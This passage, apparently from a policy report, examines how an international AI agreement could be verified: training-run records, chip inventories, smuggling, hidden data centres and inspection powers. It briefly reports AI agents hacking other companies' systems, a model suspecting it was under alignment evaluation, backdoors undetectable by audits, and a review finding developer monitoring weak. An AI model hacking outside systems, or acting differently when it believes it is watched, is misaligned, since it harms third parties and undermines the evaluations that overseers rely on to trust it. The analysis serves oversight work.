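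The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the number of inspectors. Shavit's scheme needs special firmware and security features that many existing chips lack, and a state that could extract a chip's keys could also falsify its logs. Shavit relies on physical inspection to reveal most such tampering. Chips also run work other than AI training, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs the firmware should log, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

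The scheme also assumes that inspectors can recognise a forged record, which Shavit left as an open problem. The verifier has an advantage because the developer must commit to its record without knowing which tests it will face. The verifier can build up a collection of secret tests, much as the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods.

### Traces of the training data

Choi and colleagues added a test that is based on memorisation and needs much less computation. Just after a language model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it was not trained on, and the effect then fades. If the record is true, each checkpoint should show this effect most strongly for the data recorded immediately before it.

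The size of the effect also puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor sets aside text that the model never trained on and finds the memorisation score that 10% of this text falls below. Much less of the real training data should fall below that score. If 2% of the declared data does, the developer could have skipped at most about 20% of it (2% ÷ 10%).

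Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They also used public Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They simulated several false records for GPT-2.

| Planted falsehood | What the tests found |
| --- | --- |
| Two different runs joined together | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the text from before the join |
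| Invented checkpoints | The usual memory pattern was missing, even when testing only 1% of the data |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data left out | The memory test distinguished each case from an honest segment |
| Undeclared data added to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% of a different kind | The memory test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far and repeating the segment exposed the difference |

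The new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute. That figure excludes repeated segments, each of which would add 5.6% in an experiment with 18 segments.

The last row of the table matters most for safety rules. An auditor can't test the model's memory of text the auditor doesn't know about, so finding undisclosed data depends on repeating the right segment of the training run. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The methods also can't yet detect the small additions that could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The tests are therefore better at checking how much training took place than at proving that nothing harmful went into it.

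The memory effect is stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but seems weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues didn't test any model with more than a billion parameters, and they warn that a combination of deceptions might defeat tests that detect each one separately.

### Work since 2025

Choi and colleagues assumed that the auditor could see the data, weights and code and would keep them secret. No rival state would accept that arrangement. One answer is the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025, where the tests would run without either side being able to read the other's data.

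Another option is a zero-knowledge proof of the training itself. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, note that more and more rules use training compute to decide which models need oversight, but that enforcement still depends on companies' own reports. They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and they list 13 open problems. The proof of concept would cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. It would also work only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and many leading models are not dense.

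Peigné and colleagues put the limit of earlier proof systems at about 13 billion parameters. FlashProve has since worked on a model with 400 billion parameters, but only for inference. A training step takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text, and the proof must also show that each step started from the weights the previous one produced. Proving only a sample of the steps could limit the extra computation. If proofs of training had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, proving one step in a thousand would add about 7% to the compute for a run. Nobody knows whether proofs of training can reach such a low overhead.

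Amodo Design's June 2026 notes on verification algorithms cover both inference and training. Amodo expects the tools to gradually become harder to fool and able to check more precise claims. It wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and to keep everything else secret.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and data on the use of compute. This would be a good way to find training runs that a company had left out of its records, because an engineer's complaint about a failed run is evidence that the run took place. It would work less well against a small group that kept its work off the company's systems. The article calls robust verification by low-tech methods "completely feasible"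 if there is enough political will.

### When the model produces its own data

Most of these methods were designed for training on a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the data are the model's own attempts at tasks, so the developer can't commit to them at the start. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to this kind of training, and Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to it.

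This is a serious gap, since reinforcement learning now contributes much to the capabilities of the leading models. A record of pre-training alone could be true and still leave out the stage at which a model became good at hacking.

A verifier could perhaps combine the two kinds of check. Each attempt is a piece of inference, and the evidence that *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting is meant to identify every pass through the model and the hardware that performed it. An auditor could pick an attempt at random, reconstruct the weights as they were at that moment, replay the attempt, rerun the scoring program and then repeat the update that followed. By the usual sampling formula, replaying one attempt in a thousand would probably expose a developer who had falsified 3,000 attempts.

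Replaying attempts would be a strong check on those that take place entirely on the developer's chips. But models also train by using websites and other outside software, and the auditor can't make a website behave as it did last month. The auditor would have to accept the developer's recording of what the website sent, unless a network tap had captured the same data. Each update also changes the weights, so replaying one attempt might first require repeating many training steps.

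### Why a true record may not show that a model is safe

Even a complete and accurate record describes only how the developer made the model. Shavit notes that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of training. A limit on compute is therefore easier to verify than a limit on abilities, but it is less directly related to the danger.

Reading the training data isn't enough to determine whether an account of a training run is false. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

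Good behaviour in tests of the finished model is weaker evidence of how it will behave at other times if the model considers that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A verified record still makes tests more informative, because auditors can be sure they have the right model, choose tests to suit its training data, and compare checkpoints to find out when a worrying behaviour appeared. But no training record can prove that a model is safe, so developers could not use one to meet an agreement that required such proof.

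### Whether to verify inference first

Because training is difficult to check, some researchers want to begin by verifying a simpler claim, that chips run only approved models. Plan A does this first and adds verified training later. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (December 2026) warned against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into that first stage. Lui doesn't consider inference-only verification useless or suggest going straight to verified training.

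The technical evidence mostly supports starting verification with inference. Proofs of inference already work on a large model, while a proof of concept for training may be three years away. An inference check also doesn't require the developer to hand over its training data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Inference-only checks could also give governments time to develop something better. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that they might have about two years, one while they put the checks in place and another before developers found ways around them.

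Lui explains that inference-only checks could help support a coordinated pause on training, while training verification is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Governments that won't accept a complete pause would therefore have little use for inference-only checks by themselves. Companies also need training to repair faults in existing models, so a strict pause could become unpopular even among people who support a slowdown.

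Training and inference also overlap. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that serves customers from inference that forms part of a training programme inside the company. Attempts generated on approved chips could therefore still help reinforcement learning elsewhere. The best reply is that the approved model's weights stay fixed, so its attempts would probably teach a secret model less and less as the secret model improved. The developer would also still need hidden chips to update the secret model. These constraints limit how much the developer could gain, but a strong model's answers can still be useful for training a weaker one.

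Lifland's work suggests a problem with allowing some training. If an agreement delays only the large runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, and progress may jump when the runs resume. An agreement that allowed training below a limit would therefore also require verifiers to check how much compute goes to research. A rule that allowed only inference would stop research experiments too, provided that verifiers could detect small training jobs.

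Plan A's order seems right for deployment, where governments could install inference checks as soon as they work. But Lui's warning seems right about research. If governments start serious work on training records only after installing those checks, a pause meant to be temporary could last for years because nobody could verify anything else.

### A trial with planted falsehoods

In nearly all the experiments on training records, researchers tested their own defences. In a blind trial, one group would train models and write the records, a second would plant falsehoods in some of the records, and a third would audit them without knowing which were false.

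The organisers could use 100 honest records and 20 examples of each of the five deceptions. If the auditors caught all 20 examples of one kind, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If they accused none of the 100 honest developers, the rate of false accusations would probably be below 3%. The organisers should vary the size of the falsehoods and limit the auditors to a fixed share of the original compute, such as 1%.

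With small models, this would take little computation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, repeating the GPT-2 experiment takes about 7 × 10^18 operations, or less than five hours on one H100. All 200 runs would need about 40 chip-days. A model with ten billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training data would take nearly 350 chip-days, so the organisers could train only a few that large, to show whether the methods work better or worse as models grow.

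The most useful figure would be the smallest amount of undisclosed data that the auditors could reliably find. If they missed an extra 5% of data whenever it was concentrated in a few segments, an agreement shouldn't depend on rules about what data a model may be trained on, although it could still limit total compute.

Half of the runs should include reinforcement learning, some of it using outside websites and tools. If the auditors caught falsehoods in ordinary training but not in reinforcement learning, governments would have good reason to rely on inference-only checks for longer. If they caught falsehoods in both at a reasonable cost, a treaty could allow limited training much sooner than the estimate for zero-knowledge proofs suggests.

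## Whether hidden computing can be kept too small to matter

Sensors and training records cover only the chips a verifier already knows about. A state could pass every check at its declared data centres while training a forbidden model in an undeclared building. To limit that risk, the verifier has to find out how many AI chips exist and where nearly all of them are.

### An account of every chip

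The verifier takes the number of chips that factories have made, subtracts those that inspectors have counted at declared sites and those it knows have been destroyed, and looks for the rest.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. It calculates equivalence from a chip's top speed, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the share of AI-relevant compute in large, declarable data centres at about 99%.

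A count of AI computing power can leave out phones and laptops because, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains, small chips wired together lose much of their nominal power to delays and lack of memory.

Public figures are too rough to reveal a small hidden stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Errors for different chips should partly cancel out, but even a 5% error in the total would equal a million H100 equivalents. The database also leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

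Manufacturers' own records would be much more precise, if the verifier could see them.

| Record | What it contributes | Where a gap can open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory output | The number of working chips made | A state may understate what its own factories produce |
| Sales and shipping | The buyer and delivery address of each chip | Buyers may pass chips on |
| Serial numbers | A match between chips sold and chips found | A label may not belong to the chip that carries it |
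| Destruction records | Chips to remove from the account | A chip listed as scrap may still work |

If operators reported 2% of 20 million chips as broken each year, 400,000 chips would drop out of the inventory annually. Inspectors would therefore need to see those chips destroyed, because operators could otherwise report working chips as broken and keep using them.

Inspectors would also need to check warehouses. The gap between 20 million chips sold and 16 million operating comes from Epoch AI's assumption that chips take about three months to go into service. A chip in a box uses no electricity and gives off no heat, so inspectors can locate it only through paperwork or a visit.

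New chips are easier to track than chips already sold because the supply chain is narrow. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, American and Chinese auditors would watch the factories and check that new chips went only to licensed customers. For those already sold, the auditors would have to rely on the makers' customer records.

### What smuggling reveals about the gaps

American export controls are a real-world test of how well chips can be traced. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips and has refused licences for China by default (C4ADS, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026), but many reached China anyway.

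Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It combines two calculations. One adds up alleged diversions, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the volume each handles and gives about 700,000. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

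One of the largest alleged cases came to light through a comparison of imports with equipment on site, which a treaty verifier would also make. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. Megaspeed and a case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro make up about 90% of the alleged total, so the estimate depends heavily on both.

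It depends even more on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80%, and it says the evidence isn't enough to determine the right figure.

A treaty verifier might do better or worse than this. American officials can't inspect Chinese data centres, and selling these chips isn't illegal within China. A treaty would give inspectors access and oblige the Chinese government to help. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would find them. But journalists were able to estimate the size of the market because its sellers need to attract customers, which a secret government programme wouldn't have to do.

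### How Plan A arrives at its figure

A supplement to Plan A estimates how much AI compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement. When the agreement started, a competent effort could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. It comes from modelling a diversion effort, because nobody has a count of missing chips.

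The 98.5% tracking figure leaves 1.5% untracked, which is just above the top of this range. The low end, 0.1%, is optimistic: if the interval leaves equal chances on both sides, the authors give only a 10% chance that the hidden share would be that small. Verification schemes that take 0.1% as their target therefore depend on an unlikely outcome, and about 1% would be a safer assumption.

The amount of computing that a given percentage represents also depends on the date. Plan A's scenario has a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the total sold by the end of 2025.

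| Hidden share | Of 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | Of 200 million H100e (start of 2029) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.75% | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 3 million |

The middle row matches the project's median of 1.5 million H100e, which doesn't yet allow for the chance that someone detects the effort.

This growth also explains how Plan A's range can lie below the present level of smuggling. The 660,000 H100e already smuggled would be 0.33% of a stock of 200 million. But if smuggled chips stayed at 3% of the stock, they would reach six million H100e, twice the highest figure in the table. Plan A's estimate therefore depends on governments tightening controls well before the agreement begins. It also covers only what China could hide from the United States. A Chinese verifier would need a separate estimate for American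 chips.

### Looking for the buildings

The verifier can also look for hidden data centres without relying on manufacturers' records. Their size depends mostly on electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The table applies that figure to hidden sites and assumes, as before, that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

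| Hidden chips (H100e) | Electricity | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 110 megawatts | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 550 megawatts | 6 days |
| 1.5 million | 1.6 gigawatts | 2 days |

Satellite images work best for the largest sites, at the bottom of the table. A one-gigawatt site needs the output of a power station, covers a large area and takes many months to build. Images can establish a minimum number of large sites, but they can't show that there are no others. An 11-megawatt site might look like a warehouse or a small factory.

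Thermal images can help find hidden data centres because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. But many industrial plants give off as much heat, so heat alone doesn't show that a building is a data centre. Thermal images are probably most useful for checking a building that is already suspected because of other evidence.

If the verifier could obtain them, power records would cover small sites too. Inspectors would have reason to visit a customer that draws 11 megawatts day and night and sells no product. But a government that wants to cheat may control the grid operator, and some sites generate their own electricity. Power use is also becoming a weaker clue, because the same amount of computing needs less electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's consumption for each H100e fell from about 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 to 1.1 kilowatts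 at the end of 2025.

Customs and financial records can help investigators detect large chip purchases. At $40,000 for an H100, 10,000 cost $400 million and 100,000 cost $4 billion. Such purchases usually leave invoices, shipping documents and bank transfers, and investigators used such records in the smuggling cases. The records help much less when a state makes chips in its own factories and pays for them from a secret budget.

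Governments sometimes publish evidence of their own chip purchases. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military had published over three years, and found that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. Such documents are good evidence about ordinary military purchasing, but a programme meant to violate a treaty would presumably not publish them.

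Spies and intercepted messages may be the only way to find a small site whose owner controls its power, chips and budget. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that they don't yet have all the tools they need. An agency that finds a site must still persuade other governments that it exists, perhaps without revealing how it knows.

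Whistleblowers can provide evidence that an agency can't get on its own. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites, and argues that a state could never be sure that none of the technicians maintaining it would report it. The argument is weaker for a single building with a small, loyal staff. If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reports it that year is 63% with 100 people but only 10% with ten.

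Together, these methods seem likely to find a hidden site with a million chips and quite likely to miss one with 10,000. For sites between those sizes, the chance of detection depends heavily on how long the site operates, because most of the evidence accumulates slowly. A site with 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a month, but its owner would need far longer to build and equip it, and the verifier has the best chance of finding it during that time.

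### What 10,000 chips could do

Ten thousand chips are 0.05% of the stock at the end of 2025, which is half of Plan A's most optimistic share. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would take 290 days to perform 10^26.

This would be reassuring if the leading models needed far more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, did not need far more than that. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

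The next day, backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Plan A could safely make algorithms public only if every cluster able to use them was under surveillance, and that unmonitored compute might already be dangerous or close to it. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so the later stages of training don't weaken the argument. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement concerned most of the year's models, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

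Nesov's point is correct but doesn't help the verifier much. 100,000 hidden chips, only 0.5% of the end-2025 stock, would complete a run ten times larger in the same 290 days. No realistic method of chip accounting can rule out a hidden run on the scale of most 2026 Claude models.

Better algorithms make it harder to keep hidden computing too small to matter, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many tests to put models from different years on one scale of ability, and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, the amount of hidden computing large enough to matter would shrink quickly.

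| Years of progress | Operations for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 290 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 32 hours | 46 |

The rate is uncertain. One informal estimate is that the compute later developers need to match an existing model falls by as much as 60-fold a year. Critics objected that this estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

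The table shows how a state could match an existing model. Companies already sell models that capable, so a secret copy would add little danger unless the agreement had withdrawn those models or the state wanted one without safeguards. The hidden project would be a much greater threat if it could build more capable models than the agreement allows.

### Why a secret project would be slower

Making a better model takes more than a final training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed more to recent growth in capabilities. A project with enough chips for one final run might have none left for the experiments needed to design it.

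A simple model gives an idea of the handicap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labour here includes work done by AI. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100e. If half went to research, as at OpenAI, its research compute was about 600,000 H100e. A hidden project with 10,000 H100e would have one-sixtieth as much, and 60^0.45 is about 6.3.

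| Hidden chips | Slowdown with the same research labour | Slowdown with a tenth of the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 22 times |
| 100,000 | 2 times | 8 times |

By this formula, ten years of secret research on 10,000 chips, with as much labour as Anthropic had, would achieve what Anthropic could have achieved in about 19 months. The slowdown is greater in Plan A's scenario, where a covert project has about 500,000 H100e and declared research has about 100 million. That 200-fold difference alone makes the covert project's progress about 11 times slower than that of declared research.

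The handicap may be larger if AI does most of the research, because AI researchers run on chips and a project short of compute would also be short of labour. If AI did all the labour, progress would slow in direct proportion to the cut in compute. A tenfold cut would then make progress ten times slower, compared with 2.8 times if labour stayed the same. Larsen's best guess for an AI-driven acceleration is about six times slower.

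AI can also help the cheater. If it can replace most of the human researchers, fewer people need to know the secret and could report it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far AI has replaced researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's research had accelerated, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found most informative. According to Tadepalli, the assessment attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have increased its research compute at the same time.

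A hidden project also needs training data, but this seems the smallest obstacle for a state, which can collect text before the agreement starts and generate more with models it already has.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a state with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and gain a decisive advantage. The calculation predates Kaplan's statement, so anyone relying on it should check how much compute it assumes a frontier model needs. But the statement mainly suggests that final training runs need less compute, so it would change a forecast less if experiments are what limit progress.

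A hidden project's slower pace protects the complying side only while that side continues its own research. If an agreement stops declared research altogether, a hidden project working at a tenth of the normal speed will eventually take the lead. Verifiers can therefore tolerate more hidden computing under a slowdown than under a long halt.

### Lower limits and restrictions on research

One way to allow for better algorithms is to set a lower limit, such as the 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is a hundredth of 10^26. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, 10^24 operations would achieve what 10^26 achieve today in about two and a half years. If efficiency only doubled each year, this would take more than six and a half years.

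A lower limit has no direct effect on a cheater, because hidden chips are outside the rules whatever the limit is. It helps against hidden projects mainly by reducing the legal experiments a cheater could learn from. The treaty's restrictions on dangerous research would do the same.

Plan A instead tries to keep hidden projects behind by expanding declared compute while heavily restricting new algorithms. The reasoning is that algorithms, unlike a warehouse full of chips, can leak to a secret project. Tom Davidson, a critic of this approach, calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. In discussing its Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project treated the reverse policy as a serious alternative. That policy would let algorithms improve but tightly restrict the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30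 years.

In the same discussion, one commenter wanted to penalise researchers for sharing advances, so that efficient algorithms would spread more slowly. Another pointed out that if American and Chinese officials worked inside the laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it secretly. Restricting publication would therefore keep such an algorithm from smaller groups, but not from the two governments, which could hide the most chips.

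Limits could also apply to a model's ability instead of its training compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Gains from better algorithms would then count towards the limit automatically. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Inspectors also can't measure the loss of a model they don't know exists, so the proposal would improve the rules for declared sites but wouldn't help with hidden ones.

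### Measurements that would narrow the range

Governments could start with a trial census. The United States and a few allies could give auditors the serial numbers of every AI chip delivered to one region, have them visit the sites and publish the share of chips they couldn't account for. If honest bookkeeping errors alone came to 2%, no verifier could find a hidden 0.5% of chips through paperwork. The census should include scrapped chips and those still in warehouses.

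A second exercise could test the search for buildings. Analysts would receive satellite images, thermal images and power records for an area containing real data centres of various sizes, but would not be told where the centres were. If they found all of 30 sites of about 100 megawatts, the true miss rate for sites of that size would probably be below 10%. Their results for 10-megawatt sites would be more informative, because sites become too small to stand out at roughly that size. The test would be easier than a real search because nobody would have tried to hide the buildings.

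The laboratories hold most of the evidence about algorithms. Kaplan's article published the loss of Anthropic's models over time, in response to similar data from OpenAI. If each model's training compute were also published, outsiders could calculate how fast efficiency improves without relying on compute estimates that Kaplan considers too high. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures.

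The most important unknown is how much research a small stock of chips can support. With the exponent of 0.45 on compute in the formula above, a project with a sixtieth of the compute would be about six times slower. An exponent of 0.2 would make it only about twice as slow, and one of 0.7 would make it nearly 18 times slower. A laboratory could measure this by giving equally skilled teams the same research problem and very different amounts of compute, then comparing how much each improved its model's efficiency. If the teams with a sixtieth of the compute made half as much progress, even 10,000 hidden chips would be a serious threat under a long halt. If they made almost no progress, a verifier could concentrate on finding stocks of 100,000 chips or more, which are much harder to hide.

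## Whether companies and states would allow it, and who would do it

Every method of checking a data centre requires the right to enter the building, attach equipment or demand records. Lawmakers have so far given outsiders very few such rights over AI developers.

### What outsiders may check today

The European Commission has some of the broadest legal powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) reports that since 2 August the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, it can request access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Act also allows unannounced on-site inspections of real-world trials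 of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but this power does not extend to searching a data centre for a secret training run.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a company's research. The Commission has reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies' AI agents hacked other companies' systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such testing. A company accused of a hidden training run could make the same argument.

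Three American states rely mainly on publication and reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe these duties for large developers:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
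| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Neither the EU's Act nor these state laws appear to let inspectors visit developers' data centres unannounced or put monitoring equipment on their chips. Illinois comes closest among the states with its annual audits, but companies have months to prepare for each one. California's protection of whistleblowers may do more to expose secret work, because an engineer can report a training run that is not recorded in any document.

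The US government has more influence over AI companies than its formal powers suggest. An executive order in June asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews is confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish it. Although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government could probably use this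 leverage to persuade a company to admit inspectors, even without an inspection law.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord's remaining layer of oversight is internal monitoring (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

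None of the four layers involves government inspectors or verified hardware. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no fine. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Still, the accord leaves open making these steps law, and it shows that the leading companies accept outside auditors in principle.

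### What a cooperative review could conclude

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows how much an outside auditor can learn when the company cooperates. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

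Anthropic showed METR confidential examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR was also judging Anthropic's argument, so its review doesn't help establish whether a company has undisclosed chips or training runs. An auditor with the same access could tell a regulator that a company's reasoning is weak, but couldn't assure a rival government that the company's account is complete.

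### What an inspecting organisation would need

The inspecting organisation would need legal authority to enter without the operator's agreement on the day. An auditing contract gives access only while the company finds it worthwhile, and a company hiding something serious would rather end an audit than go through with it. A law or treaty could make refusal itself a violation.

It would also need people who understand chips, networks, cryptography and AI training, and who can work with classified information. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4, the assurance level meant to withstand deliberate deception, may require security clearances and staff from several jurisdictions. These requirements conflict when the parties are rivals, because the United States is very unlikely to clear a Chinese inspector, or China an American one. This is a good reason to prefer designs in which machines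 analyse the secret data and people see only the results.

The number of inspectors needed is manageable but large for such a specialised field, and recruiting them would be harder than paying them. If the world's 16 million operating H100 equivalents were all at sites with 100,000 each, there would be 160 sites. Posting 30 resident inspectors at each, as at the Votkinsk missile factory, would take 4,800 people, about 17 times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. At the top of the IAEA's pay range, they would cost about $620 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the price of the chips.

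An auditor's independence depends largely on who pays for the audit. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. A non-profit body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American public companies.

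Having several teams protects against one corrupt or careless team only if the teams are separate. Keeping them separate will be difficult for some years. In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* named only three organisations, Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND, that were hiring people to build prototype verification systems. Two audit teams could easily employ people who used to work together and buy the same tap from the same supplier.

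Protecting secrets takes workplace rules as well as cryptography. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored devices, making them work on the company's premises and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. The public would get a redacted report, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full one. Customer data need separate safeguards because a company can waive its own trade secrets but not necessarily its users' privacy. Automated checks in a sealed room would avoid most of the privacy problem, as long as nobody reads users' conversations when a check fails.

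Military work is the hardest case. An agreement could exempt data centres that run military or intelligence workloads, but a verifier would learn no more about exempt chips than about hidden ones. If 3% of a country's chips were exempt, they would provide twice as much unmonitored compute as the 1.5% that Plan A expects to remain untracked. A better compromise would be to cap the number of military chips, keep them in separate halls, and let inspectors count them but not examine what they run. The other side would then at least know how much compute was going unexamined.

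### Four kinds of inspector

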